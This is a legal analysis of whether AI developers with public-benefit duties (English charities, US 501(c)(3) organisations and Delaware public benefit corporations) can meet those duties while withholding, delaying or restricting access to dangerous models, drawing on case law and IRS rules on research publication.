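# Can withholding AI models satisfy a legal duty to benefit the public?

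## What a legal duty to benefit the public requires

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a legal duty to benefit the public. A few are charities, and others are companies whose charters commit them to a public benefit as well as to profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of these companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015. Both now withhold some abilities of their strongest models from the general public, largely because attackers could use those abilities against computer systems.

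Suppose a developer with a legal duty to benefit the public trains a model, and its testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks. The board decides not to release it. This decision protects some people from attacks, but it denies many others a tool that might have helped them write software or study disease. The board could argue that it has met its duty because preventing harm is a benefit, or that the duty is suspended until the model is safe. A critic could reply that the board has broken the duty because the public was supposed to benefit from the work and has received nothing from it.

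Whether withholding a model can satisfy the duty depends on the organisation's legal form, the wording of its purposes and how much it withholds. An organisation might keep a model completely secret, delay its release, limit access to approved users, or release a public version with some abilities blocked.

### Three legal forms

In England and Wales, the duty comes with being a charity. Under section 2 of the Charities Act 2011, a purpose is charitable only if it fits a description on Parliament's list, such as the advancement of education or health, and is also for the public benefit. Section 4 calls this second condition the public benefit requirement. Under that section, a purpose is not presumed to benefit the public just because it is, for example, educational. The section also leaves the meaning of "public benefit" to existing charity law, which in practice means decided cases.

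The regulator, the Charity Commission, condensed those cases into a two-part test in *Public benefit: the public benefit requirement* (2013). Under the "benefit aspect", a charity's purpose must have an identifiable benefit, proved by evidence where necessary, and any resulting harm must not outweigh that benefit. Under the "public aspect", the purpose must benefit the public in general or a sufficient section of it. Any personal benefit to individuals or organisations must be incidental, meaning a necessary result or by-product of carrying out the purpose. The Commission assesses each purpose separately, so a strong benefit from one cannot make up for a lack of benefit from another. It enforces the duty day to day, and charities also answer to the High Court. The test's rules on harm and proof come largely from decisions of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

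An American charity is subject to both state and federal law. State law governs it as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general enforces its charitable purposes. Federal law separately determines whether it pays income tax. Most charities are exempt as 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers charitable, scientific, educational and similar bodies. The federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), can withdraw the exemption.

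Under a Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), an exempt body must be both organised and operated exclusively for exempt purposes. The first requirement concerns its founding documents and the second its activities. It must also serve a public rather than a private interest. The IRS's *Operational Test Internal Revenue Code Section 501c3* explains that "exclusively" leaves room for some other activity: an organisation passes if it engages primarily in activities that accomplish exempt purposes, and fails if more than an insubstantial part of its activities does not.

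The third form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is a for-profit company rather than a charity. Its charter names one or more specific public benefits. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Only stockholders who together hold a minimum stake can sue to enforce that balance.

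The three forms treat avoided harm differently. Delaware's definition of a public benefit expressly includes a "reduction of negative effects" on people or communities, so a PBC's directors can cite the statute when they withhold a dangerous product. American tax law offers narrower support. Testing products for public safety is an exempt purpose in its own right, but the regulation is aimed at consumer goods such as electrical products. The English test weighs harm against benefit, so avoiding harm helps a charity's case, but the charity must still show a benefit.

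### Purpose and decision

A charity's purpose is what it exists to achieve. The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law relating to public benefit* (2013) treats purposes and the activities that further them as closely related but distinct. A body whose purpose fails the two-part test is not a charity. If the purpose passes but the trustees, who run the charity, pursue it badly, the body is still a charity and the trustees are in breach of duty.

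Withholding a particular model is nearly always a decision of this second, everyday sort. The trustees of a charity that develops AI must carry out its purpose in a way that benefits the public, but they do not have to prove again with each model that AI research is worthwhile, just as the trustees of a historic building do not have to prove its architectural merit every year. According to the Charity Commission's *Public benefit: running a charity* (2013), the decisions that matter for this duty are those that affect how people benefit or who can benefit. A decision about release usually affects both.

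Trustees are legally required to choose from the range of decisions that trustees could properly make in the circumstances. If that range includes several options, neither the courts nor the Commission will choose for them. Most disputes over release would therefore be about how the board exercised its discretion, and a judge who would have released the model might still uphold a decision to withhold it.

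Trustees' discretion has limits, however. They must act in good faith, use their powers for the purposes for which they hold them, and consider all relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. A board that never asked what the public would lose if it withheld a model would be open to legal challenge, even if the model really was dangerous. So would a board that withheld a model to protect a commercial lead and considered the danger only afterwards.

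The Commission also advises trustees to identify and minimise risks of harm to beneficiaries or the wider public, and to make sure that any harm is a minor consequence of the charity's work. This advice is good practice rather than a legal requirement, but trustees must have regard to it and need good reasons to depart from it. It favours caution, since a charity that released a model knowing that it could disable hospitals or power grids would struggle to describe the damage as minor.

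Caution alone does not necessarily fulfil the duty. In the Charity Commission's analysis, trustees must provide the kind of public benefit that is inherent in their own charity's purpose. A school that opens its buildings for adult classes in the evening does some good, but contributes little to its duty to educate children. By the same reasoning, withholding a dangerous model would count differently for two AI charities with different purposes. If a charity exists to protect people from dangerous AI, withholding the model is close to its core work. If it exists to advance education by making AI tools widely available, withholding the model is at best a justified limit on its work, and it must still educate people by other means. Whether withholding a model fulfils the duty may therefore depend more on the wording of the charity's purpose than on the facts about the model.

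American law is similarly tolerant of single decisions, though it applies different tests. The federal operational test covers an organisation's activities as a whole, so withholding one model would rarely determine its tax status unless that model accounted for a large part of its work. In Delaware, a director's decision about how to balance competing interests generally stands if it is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

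The English guidance makes no provision for putting the duty on hold. A decision to delay release is judged like any other, by whether it falls within the range of decisions that trustees can properly make. The Charity Commission does decide how much time to give trustees to put matters right, but only once it has concluded that they are failing in their duty. Repeated refusals to release models would raise doubts about the charity's purpose itself. In the rare cases where a charity can no longer carry out a purpose for the public benefit, the Commission takes this as a sign that the purpose is at fault and, if possible, helps the trustees redefine it. A charity founded to share advanced models would be in this position if it could build only models too dangerous to share.

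### Degrees of withholding

Permanent secrecy is the hardest restriction to defend. Nobody outside the organisation uses the model or learns anything from it, so the only benefit is the harm avoided. Evidence of that harm has to come from tests and forecasts, which the developer usually controls. The Charity Commission considers harm only on the basis of evidence, never personal views, and requires clear and substantial evidence where a charity's benefit is obvious. It wrote that standard for people who object to a charity's purpose, but a charity that gives the public nothing because its own model is dangerous is unlikely to face an easier one.

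If a company delays releasing a model, the public gets the benefit late. Anthropic delayed its Mythos class of models, which is more powerful than its earlier ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the company first judged the model too dangerous to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, and in June 2026 it released a version to everyone. When a company states a condition for release, outsiders have something to check. Without a condition or a date, it is difficult to tell a delay from permanent secrecy.

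In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, the law professor Darryll Jones (2025) sees delay as part of the purpose of OpenAI's founding charity. Jones compares the charity to an organisation that seeks a cure for a fatal disease and holds it back until it is sure it is not releasing a fatal virus instead. The comparison is a persuasive defence of delay because the cure eventually reaches patients, but it lends much less support to a developer that never releases anything.

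Vetted access means that only people or organisations the developer has checked and approved may use the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, offered Claude Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By November it had widened access, letting organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Axios noted that OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners.

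Neither company is an English charity, but the English rules show why the change between June and November would matter to a charity. The rules set no minimum number of beneficiaries, but a purpose fails the public aspect if everyone who can ever benefit belongs to a fixed, named group, or if the criterion for choosing beneficiaries has no rational connection with the purpose. Trustees who later narrow the group need proper reasons, and the smaller group must still be a sufficient section of the public for that purpose. An application process with published criteria fits these rules far better than a list of chosen partners does.

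The Charity Commission's analysis accepts safety as a reason to control access. Its example is an amateur sports charity that limits its facilities to members, and it adds that the arrangements for joining should be transparent and fair. The analogy with AI is imperfect, since an unsafe sports ground mainly endangers the people on it, while a misused model endangers strangers. If anything, this difference strengthens the case for restricting access, but it also makes it more important that whoever controls access chooses well who gets it.

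Releasing a public version with some abilities blocked withholds the least. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, using the same underlying model with safeguards added. When a user's question touches certain topics, such as some in cybersecurity, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. The public plainly benefits from such a release, so the remaining question is whether the block is wider than the danger requires. Boards have the most room for judgment on questions of that kind.

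A developer can also publish what a model discovers while withholding the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter a copy. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which proved that a standard problem in logic can be solved in far less computing time than a long-standing hypothesis implied it would need. An internal research version of Claude found the result. Anyone may read, check and reuse the paper, but publishing it does not let them use the model.

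Under an IRS audit guide, one way for a scientific charity's research to count as directed toward benefiting the public is to publish the resulting information in a form available to the interested public. A charity that kept a model secret but published the discoveries it made with the model would have a respectable argument under this test. The argument would be weaker if the research was meant to produce the model itself.

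### Facts that decide a case

Whatever the legal form, much the same facts bear on whether a restriction performs the duty or defeats it.

Whether withholding a model satisfies the duty depends first on exactly what the developer withheld and from whom. "The model" may mean the weights, use of the model through a website, one hazardous ability, or the scientific findings behind it, and a good reason to withhold one may not justify withholding the others. Price also matters, because some people may be unable to afford a model that is open to everyone in principle. The Charity Commission lists charging among the things that limit who can benefit, and a charity that charges more than people of modest means can afford must make more than token provision for them.

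Meeting the duty also depends on who benefits. The wider public benefits if approved security firms use a restricted model to repair software that everyone relies on, but the benefit is private if those firms mainly gain an advantage over competitors who failed to get access. One example in the IRS regulation is an art museum that exhibits and sells work by unknown local artists and passes 90% of the price to them. The museum promotes the arts but fails the test because the benefit to the artists is substantial and more than incidental. An AI charity that gave a few companies exclusive use of a valuable model would be open to the same objection, even if its fears about wider release were sincere.

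How much deference decision-makers can expect depends partly on who they are and what evidence they had. A board is in a strong position under all three forms if it commissioned tests, recorded the expected benefits of release alongside the risks, and had no personal stake in the outcome. Its position is weaker if it relied on a general feeling that the technology was frightening, and weaker still if the people who made the decision own shares whose value depends on the outcome.

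A restriction is easier to justify if someone can review it. Evidence about danger goes out of date as defenders repair the flaws that a model could exploit, safeguards improve, and rivals release models with the same abilities. A decision to withhold a model that was permissible when it was made may not be permissible a year later, if withholding the model can no longer prevent the harm or the harm is no longer likely. Setting a date for reconsideration, stating a condition for release, or letting rejected applicants appeal would help show that the developer is still exercising its discretion.

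Finally, it matters whether the developer profited from the restriction, though profit does not in itself breach the duty. Jones notes that American tax law tolerates even enormous profits in a charity if they result from good works, and gives Harvard University as an example. But Jones also says that releasing technology freely, and only after proving it safe, implies a financial sacrifice. A developer that gives up revenue by withholding a model can use its accounts as some evidence of its motives. One that sells the restricted model to approved customers at a high price, while its rivals' customers have no access, has to show that it would have imposed the same restriction without the profit.

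## English rulings on harm, proof and who must benefit

The leading English cases on public benefit concern animal experiments, cloistered nuns, the children of tobacco workers, a private hospital and fee-paying schools. Applying them to a withheld AI model requires careful analogy. Only the reasoning a court needed to reach its result, called the holding, binds later courts, which may choose whether to follow a judge's other remarks. Most of these cases concern a body's purpose, whereas withholding a model is usually a decision about how to pursue that purpose.

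### Harm on both sides of the scale

The National Anti-Vivisection Society campaigned for a complete ban on experiments on living animals. It claimed a charity's exemption from income tax on about £2,877 of investment income for the year to April 1943. The Special Commissioners, who heard tax appeals, found conclusive proof that such experiments had produced much medical knowledge and many cures, and that a ban would seriously obstruct further discoveries. They had no direct evidence that the campaign improved public morals, and thought that even if it did, the loss to medicine and public health would far outweigh the gain. The society lost its final appeal in the House of Lords, with one judge dissenting (*National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, 1947).

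In *Antivivisection and Charity*, Radan identifies two grounds for the decision: the society's aims were political, and the harm to medical research outweighed any benefit from abolishing vivisection. Either ground was enough to defeat the claim, so both are holdings. The political ground would apply to a body whose main purpose was to obtain a law against dangerous AI models, however real the danger. It does not apply to a charity that only withholds its own model, since that charity is not seeking legislation.

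The Lords' reasoning on harm replaced a more lenient approach from 1895, when Mr Justice Chitty held that anti-vivisection societies were charities because they intended to benefit the community, and declined to say whether the community would in fact benefit. Lord Wright objected that a judge who stayed neutral on that question could not then decide it in the societies' favour (extracts from the Lords' speeches on the legal database TaxTMI, 1947). A board's sincere belief that its model is dangerous therefore cannot settle whether withholding the model benefits the public, because a court has to form its own view from the evidence.

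The society also argued that judges could not weigh a moral benefit against a material one, but the majority rejected this. Lord Wright thought a court must foresee or imagine all the direct and indirect consequences of a proposed change and judge them as a whole.

The society is the party in these cases most like a developer that withholds a model, because it wanted to restrict a useful activity to prevent suffering. It lost because the court counted what the public would give up. A critic of a withheld model could use the same method by presenting evidence of the medical research, software and teaching that the model would have made possible.

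The developer can also draw on the decision. The commissioners had counted suffering that medicine had "either prevented or alleviated" among the benefits of animal experiments. Lord Wright defended inflicting a regulated amount of pain on some hundreds of animals because it might avert suffering for millions of people. Prevented harm was thus part of what outweighed the society's case. If a court may count the diseases that research prevents, it should arguably also count attacks prevented by restricting a model.

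The case also did not establish that restricting research is always against the public interest. An earlier judge had described a practice that caused severe suffering and had very doubtful benefits. Lord Simonds, who gave the main speech, said he might well have accepted the society's claim if the commissioners had made a similar finding about vivisection. The remark was not part of the decision, but it shows how far the result depended on the evidence. Lord Simonds added that a purpose regarded as charitable in one age may be seen differently in another. If growing knowledge shows that an established charity's purpose is harmful, its trustees should ask for a scheme to redirect the funds.

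Lord Porter, dissenting, imagined rival witnesses disputing whether a religious gift did good or harm, and saw no way to decide how far the evidence on one side must outweigh the other. The majority did not have to answer him, because the facts before them weighed so heavily on one side.

More than sixty years later, in *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), campaigners argued before the Upper Tribunal that private schools damage social mobility and that this harm should count against the schools' charitable status. The tribunal accepted that a court must weigh any alleged harm that is supported by evidence. It also said that a purpose that would ordinarily be charitable deserves great weight, and that anyone seeking to displace it must clearly demonstrate the harm. The campaigners' evidence fell far short of this. In any case, the tribunal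 thought that politicians should resolve a dispute that depended so heavily on political values.

A dispute over an AI model could fall on either side of that line. Whether a particular model can shut down a hospital's network is a factual question that experts can test. The question of whether society is better off when powerful AI is freely available is closer to the argument about private schools, and a court would probably decline to answer it. A board therefore has a stronger legal case if it defends its decision with evidence about the particular model than if it relies on a general theory about openness.

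The tribunal also rejected the argument that no single school is to blame for the effects of private education as a whole. AI developers sometimes make a similar argument. The tribunal said that a school which is one of many jointly causing harm cannot deny its own part, though someone would still have to show that the particular school contributed. By analogy, a charity could not dismiss the damage from releasing its own model just because other developers were also releasing dangerous ones. But if those other models were equally capable and freely available, the charity could fairly argue that its own release added little.

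### Whether an averted disaster can be proved

In the second line of cases, nobody could prove any benefit. *Gilmour v Coats* (1949) concerned the income of a fund for a community of Carmelite nuns. According to The Spectator's *The appeal heard and dismissed by the House of Lords*, the nuns observed strict silence, spent their time in prayer, reading and work in their cells, and did no teaching, nursing or visiting of the poor. Their prioress argued that their prayers benefited the whole world. Another argument was that their way of life edified both Catholics and non-Catholics.

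The House of Lords unanimously held that the community's purposes were not charitable. *Gilmour v Coats Revisited* (Law & Religion UK, 2016) explains that a court could act only on legal proof of benefit, and the judges considered the benefit of intercessory prayer (prayer on behalf of others) incapable of such proof. They did not find that prayer was useless. A summary of *Gilmour v Coats* records the principle that courts do not decide whether a sincerely held religion is true. It also gives a second reason for the decision, that contemplation has no provable benefit to the wider community if its results never reach the public.

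A critic could say that an averted disaster is just as impossible to prove. Nobody can show that a power station stayed open because a developer kept a model secret. The developer may believe in the danger as sincerely as the nuns believed in prayer, but outsiders usually cannot examine the model.

The comparison with the nuns' prayers fails on proof of causation. No evidence that a court could accept would have shown that the prayers benefited anyone else, but experts can investigate most of the steps between releasing a model and an attack. They can run the model against a copy of a real network and record whether it breaks in. They can also examine how quickly operators repair known flaws, what criminals have done with weaker tools, and whether an equally capable model is already on sale. Witnesses for the other side can challenge each finding.

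The anti-vivisection case supports this view, because the society lost its case because of a harm that had not happened either: scientists would miss medical discoveries if Parliament banned animal experiments. The commissioners inferred that harm from what past experiments had achieved, and the Lords relied on the inference. English courts can therefore act on a forecast. Parliament has also accepted prevention as a charitable aim, since its list of purposes begins with "the prevention or relief of poverty".

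Even so, the forecast about medicine rested on a long record of results, which a new model does not have. Tests can show convincingly what the model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would misuse it, how soon, and whether withholding it would stop them. A developer that proved only what its model can do would have shown a danger, but not that withholding the model prevented any harm.

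In *Re Hummeltenberg* (1923), someone had left money to train spiritualist mediums, and supporters said that mediums could diagnose and heal the sick. Mr Justice Russell held that the gift was not charitable because he had heard "nothing but vague expressions of opinions and belief". A board that withheld a model after reading some alarming essays, without testing the model, would have evidence about as weak.

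The meaning of public benefit is another obstacle, besides proof. In the Court of Appeal in *Gilmour*, Lord Greene said that the opposite of "beneficial to the public" was "non-beneficial to the public", not "detrimental to the public". Law & Religion UK describes this as a very high bar. If Lord Greene was right, doing no harm is not enough to make a purpose charitable. A charity that trains a dangerous model and then locks it away has averted a danger it created itself, so on the face of it the public is no better off than if the charity had never trained the model.

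If trustees already have a dangerous model, the harm that releasing it would cause is an excellent reason to withhold it, and this objection does not make that choice improper. The objection applies to the larger claim that withholding the model is itself the benefit the charity exists to provide. To support that claim, the charity would need to show some gain over never having built the model, such as knowledge of how to defend against similar models from other developers.

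That knowledge would also have to reach someone. In *Gilmour*, Lord Simonds doubted that a gift for education would be charitable if the scholars had to live in seclusion, communicate with nobody and leave no record of their studies. His comment was not part of the ruling, since the case was about religion, and he warned against applying the standard for one kind of charity to another. The Upper Tribunal nevertheless agreed that such a gift would fail, because by its nature it offered the community no benefit. Later rulings on research, such as *Re Hopkins*, concern the same problem. A laboratory that never released a model, a finding or a warning would closely resemble the secluded scholars.

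A modest amount of openness can make a gift charitable. In *Re Hetherington, decd* (1989, vLex), gifts for Masses were charitable because the court could read them as paying only for Masses said in public. The money also helped to pay the priests, which relieved the church's own funds. The court distinguished *Gilmour* and did not overrule it. An AI charity cannot make a wholly secret project charitable by relabelling it, but it can point to whatever it does give the public, such as warnings about flaws its model has found or tools for repairing them.

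### Few users and many beneficiaries

The third line of cases deals with who receives the benefit. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust Co Ltd* (1950, usually cited by its publication date of 1951), the House of Lords considered a 1930 trust that provided income for educating the children of employees and former employees of British American Tobacco and its associated companies. Nobody doubted that education was beneficial, but the Lords held that these children were not a section of the public, even though there were more than 110,000 eligible employees, according to a summary of the case.

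Lord Simonds said that the possible beneficiaries must not be "numerically negligible", and that the quality which sets them apart must not depend on their relationship to a particular individual. The trust failed the second requirement because what set the children apart was having a parent who worked for one group of companies. Lord MacDermott dissented, and Lord Cross criticised the majority in a later case. The Upper Tribunal treated *Oppenheim* as a test for ruling some groups out, so a group that passes it may still be too narrow for another reason.

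The rule also applies to how a charity spends its money. Anyone could benefit under the Educational Grants Association's stated purposes, but the tax authorities found that between 76% and 85% of the relevant income had gone to children of people connected with one company, Metal Box. In 1967 the Court of Appeal held that the association had not applied that income for charitable purposes. Lord Justice Salmon said the result would have been different if a few such children had happened to be among the members of the public who received grants. This case is a closer guide than *Oppenheim* to a single decision about access, because it concerned how a body acted under a constitution that looked sound.

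Lord Simonds returned to the question of selection in *Baddeley (Trustees of the Newtown Trust) v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1955), a case about land that Methodists in two areas of east London were to use for social and recreational purposes. According to a summary of the case, the trust failed in particular because its purposes were vague and general, so his comments on selection are best treated as an influential remark. He contrasted help that is open to everyone but useful only to a few with help that goes to "a selected few out of a larger number equally willing and able" to use it. In his example, a bridge that everyone may cross can be charitable even if hardly anyone does, but a bridge that only chosen people may cross is not charitable, however many or important they are.

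Like the bridge, an AI model is useful to almost anyone, so a developer that gives access only to selected users has to explain why it excludes everyone else. But Lord Simonds did not consider a bridge that would become dangerous if the wrong person crossed it. Safety is a better reason for selecting users than church membership, and it may be sufficient, but the bridge example does not show that it is.

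In other cases the judges also considered benefits to people who did not use the service themselves. *Incorporated Council of Law Reporting v Attorney-General* (1972) concerned a non-profit body that publishes reports of court decisions. Its readers were mostly lawyers, who used the reports to earn their living. The Court of Appeal held that the council was a charity. The judges differed over whether publishing law reports was education or some other purpose beneficial to the community, but they did not refuse charitable status because lawyers profited from the reports. The public benefits when judges and advisers know the law. However, anyone could buy the reports, so the readership was small because the material was specialised, not because the council had chosen its readers.

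*Re Resch's Will Trusts* (1969) went further, because some people could not afford the service. The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, decided the case. Its decisions are persuasive in England but not strictly binding. A testator had left money to St Vincent's Private Hospital in New South Wales, an 82-bed hospital beside a public one with more than 500 beds. In 1963 the private hospital charged between about £31 and £44 a week. It did not operate for profit, although it sometimes made a surplus.

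Lord Wilberforce upheld the gift. The private hospital benefited people who were never its patients by taking pressure off the neighbouring public hospital's beds and staff, offering a kind of nursing that the public hospital could not, and helping to raise medical standards there. He also found that the hospital did not exclude the poor as a group, because it treated some patients free or at reduced rates and insurance made the charges affordable for many others. He added in passing that a nursing home limited to the rich would not be charitable.

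In this decision, Lord Wilberforce counted the wider gains from a hospital that was, as far as its nature allowed, open to all. He did not hold that those gains would have been enough if the hospital had turned most of the public away. The Upper Tribunal said it was not easy to derive clear principles from the case.

The tribunal had to interpret *Re Resch* because the Independent Schools Council, which represented about 1,270 schools, had challenged the Charity Commission's guidance on charging fees. The average fee at the time was £12,558 a year. The tribunal held that a school whose constitution excluded the poor could not be a charity. By "poor" it meant people who could not reasonably afford the full price, a much larger group than the destitute. A school that was already a charity had to give the poor some benefit, not merely consider them.

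That benefit had to be more than a token. Above this low threshold, the trustees could decide how much to provide and in what form, and the Commission had been wrong to require whatever it considered reasonable. Among the tribunal's examples of what might count, scholarships and shared teaching were important. Putting teaching materials on the internet also counted, but probably for little, because it cost the school almost nothing and its effect was uncertain. If a developer withheld its main model and released a few teaching documents, a court might give those documents equally little weight.

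The tribunal also held that a charity could exclude the poor temporarily, and that whether a temporary inability to serve the public would disqualify it as a charity was a matter of fact and degree. This gives some support to a developer that delays release while it builds safeguards, though the tribunal did not say how long the exclusion or inability could last. It confined its decision to educational charities, so its rules apply directly to an AI charity with an educational purpose and only by analogy to others.

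### A model for fifty firms

Suppose a charity trains a model that can find and repair software flaws, but that an attacker could also use to break into networks. The trustees provide it free to fifty firms that defend power grids, water supplies and hospitals, and refuse everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a similar arrangement in real life.

The trustees have a good case on harm. They can weigh the attacks that a general release would make easier against the uses that the public loses. The public loses more than convenience, because some of the people the trustees refuse are also defending against attacks. A small clinic whose security contractor is not among the fifty may be more exposed than before if attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere. Under the anti-vivisection case, a court must consider this loss if someone presents evidence of it.

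Proof is easier here than for a model that stays completely secret. The firms can count the flaws they found and repaired, and engineers can say what an attacker could have done with them, so the charity does not have to rely entirely on having prevented a disaster. The public also receives the results as safer services, whereas the secluded scholars' results were shut away.

The hardest question is who the beneficiaries are, and this too depends on the charity's purpose. The Upper Tribunal distinguished direct benefits to people who receive a charity's main service, indirect benefits to other people whose needs the charity exists to meet, and wider benefits to the community at large. If the charity exists to protect the public from cyberattacks, households with reliable water and electricity are among the people it was set up to help. The fifty firms are then the means of reaching them,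 much as lawyers are the means by which accurate law reports help the public, so the small number of firms would matter little.

If the charity exists to advance education in AI, the same households receive only a wider and rather remote benefit. The tribunal said that the main focus must be on direct benefits, and fifty firms using a model to repair software are not obviously being educated. Unless its trustees also offered learners something substantial, such as a safer version of the model for schools, their provision could seem only token.

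How the trustees select firms matters under either purpose. If only fifty firms do this kind of work and all of them may have the model, the arrangement is open to everyone who can use it, even though few do. If five hundred firms do the work and the trustees chose fifty, the other 450 are like the people turned away from the bridge. The trustees could still defend the limit by showing that every additional user makes a leak more likely and that they chose the firms protecting the most people. According to the tribunal, trustees may adopt policies that exclude many potential beneficiaries if the policies are rational and serve the public interest.

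The trustees could not defend choosing firms for their private connections. If most of the fifty firms were on the list because they had funded the charity or shared its directors, the case would resemble that of the Metal Box children. The trustees would probably be in breach of duty even if every firm used the model well and made millions of households safer.

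## Charitable research whose results are kept secret

A charity that does research has to share what it learns. Lord Simonds's secluded scholars would have failed to qualify as a charity because they kept their work to themselves, and American tax officials and the Charity Commission have both written detailed rules on sharing research. They were mostly concerned with commercial sponsors, such as a drug company that pays a university for a discovery and wants it kept secret. The rules do not mention research that is too dangerous to share, but many of them are worded broadly enough to cover it. They give a developer less room to justify withholding a model than the general principles of harm and benefit do.

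### Three ways for research to serve the public

In the United States, section 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5) of the Treasury regulations defines a scientific organisation for tax purposes (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The organisation's research must be in the public interest, and it can meet that condition in any of three ways: by making the results available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis, by doing the research for the federal government, a state or a local authority, or by directing the research toward benefiting the public.

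The last option is the broadest, and the regulation gives four examples of it: research that helps educate college students, seeks scientific information that is then published, seeks a cure for a disease, or helps an area attract or keep industry. Only the second depends on publication, and a sponsor may own the patents that result from any of the four.

Under a separate rule, an organisation does not qualify as scientific if it keeps more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae produced by its research and does not let the public use them. This part of the regulation, which dates from 1961, does not mention software. But a model's weights define a very large mathematical function, so an examiner could reasonably treat them as a formula. In its *Audit Technique Guide*, the IRS tells examiners to look through minutes and agreements for patents, processes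 and formulae that an organisation has kept from the public.

A charity that shared most of its models and withheld one might fall within the allowance for an insubstantial portion. The regulation does not specify whether to measure that portion by number, cost or importance, which matters if the withheld model cost more than all the others together.

The rule has an exception for exclusive rights. A charity that lets only one person use an invention still counts as making it available if this is "the only practicable manner" in which the invention can benefit the public. The obvious case is a drug that no manufacturer would develop without a monopoly, but the wording is not limited to commercial obstacles. A charity could argue that letting one security agency use a dangerous model is the only practicable way for the public to benefit from it. This is the closest the regulation comes to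 a safety exception, but it does not cover a charity that lets no one use its model.

An organisation that breaks these rules does not always lose its exemption. It may do some research that serves no exempt purpose, as long as such research is not its primary purpose. An organisation that does not qualify as scientific may still qualify on other grounds, for instance as a charity that advances education. The risk is therefore greatest for an organisation whose main product is models that it never shares.

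### Secrecy for a sponsor

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how tax law applies to a set of facts. *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) concerns an exempt research organisation that took contracts from private companies. Each company paid for its project and received the results, along with any patents.

In one situation, the organisation generally published all the relevant information during a project or reasonably soon after it ended. If a discovery could be patented, the organisation waited until the sponsor had had a reasonable opportunity to apply. The IRS accepted this delay, reasoning that because the regulation lets sponsors own patents, a research body does not have to publish so early that the sponsor loses the right to one.

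In the other situation, the organisation sometimes agreed not to publish the results because the sponsor wanted to keep a process or technical data secret for business reasons. At other times it delayed publication because the sponsor wanted to control when the results became public by putting off applying for a patent. The IRS held that research on these terms was not in the public interest.

The ruling requires adequate and timely publication, and the information that a patent makes public is not enough. The organisation must disclose substantially all the information about the results that would be "useful or beneficial" to the interested public. The organisation kept its exemption despite its secret projects, but the IRS treated those projects as an unrelated business, meaning one that does not contribute importantly to the organisation's exempt purpose. Income from such a business is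 taxable.

Part of the ruling's reasoning would also apply to research kept secret for safety. The IRS required prompt publication because this kind of research benefits the public by adding to the body of useful scientific knowledge. Research kept secret for safety adds nothing to that body either. According to the summary at the head of the ruling, research withheld for longer than it takes to establish ownership is also not in the public interest, whatever the motive. On this reading, a charity with a good reason not to publish would still fail the publication test.

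A charity could reply that the IRS's conclusion covered only secrecy to "accommodate the sponsor's business interest", which took a benefit from the public and gave it to a paying company. If a charity withholds a dangerous result and nobody profits, it has made no such transfer. The IRS also allowed the timing of publication to vary with the circumstances. And a charity could argue that it may leave out the few details that would mainly help an attacker, because they are not "beneficial" to the public.

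These replies are fairly strong for a charity that publishes late or omits some hazardous detail, because the public still learns most of what it found, but they are weak for a charity that publishes nothing. That charity could not rely on the publication test and would have to show that its research benefits the public in some other way. The regulation's example of a cure for a disease suggests this is possible, since it does not require anyone to publish the cure, although patients would presumably receive it.

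The ruling's penalty also applies only if the secret work earns money. A charity that trained a model with donations and sold nothing would have no business income to tax. The IRS would then have to decide whether secret research had become the organisation's primary purpose.

The ruling is still in use. The IRS's audit guide refers examiners to it, and also to an earlier ruling against an organisation that tested drugs. That organisation's results were published in scientific and medical journals, but the tests primarily benefited the manufacturers. In *Yeah, Science! IRS Issues Guidance Section 501 (c)(3) Scientific Organizations*, the lawyer Cory Halliburton reports that the IRS restated the three ways of serving the public in a technical guide in December 2022. The IRS warned readers not to rely on the guide as its official position.

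### Benefit through a sponsor's use

The best authority for a charity that does not publish its research is *Midwest Research Institute v. United States*, decided in 1983 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri. The institute, a nonprofit in Kansas City, did research under contract for government bodies and private companies, and its reports became the sponsors' property. In one project it developed a way to restore the pile on fabric for stuffed toys, and in another it designed equipment for removing buns from their pans. The IRS accepted that the institute was tax-exempt but taxed its income from about 1,218 private projects for the years 1962 to 1970. The institute sued to recover $461,958.

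The institute relied on the regulation's example of research that helps an area attract industry. Judge Sachs held that the institute did not have to publish its results, because publication was only one of several ways to serve the public, and the example about industry would be pointless if every research body had to publish.

The government argued that the research had to benefit the region more than the sponsor, and that the results had to be generally available to the businesses they affected. The judge rejected both arguments. Under the regulation, research that encourages industry in an area is a public benefit in itself, so that benefit did not have to outweigh the sponsor's. The judge also accepted the institute's evidence that the region gained when a company used the results, rather than when the institute published them. Borrowing a phrase from an IRS ruling about loans to businesses,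 the judge called the sponsors "merely the instruments" through which the benefit reached the public.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the decision in 1984 (*Midwest Research Institute v. United States*). Its short opinion treated the trial judge's conclusions about the tax as findings of fact that were not clearly wrong, so it adds little to the legal reasoning.

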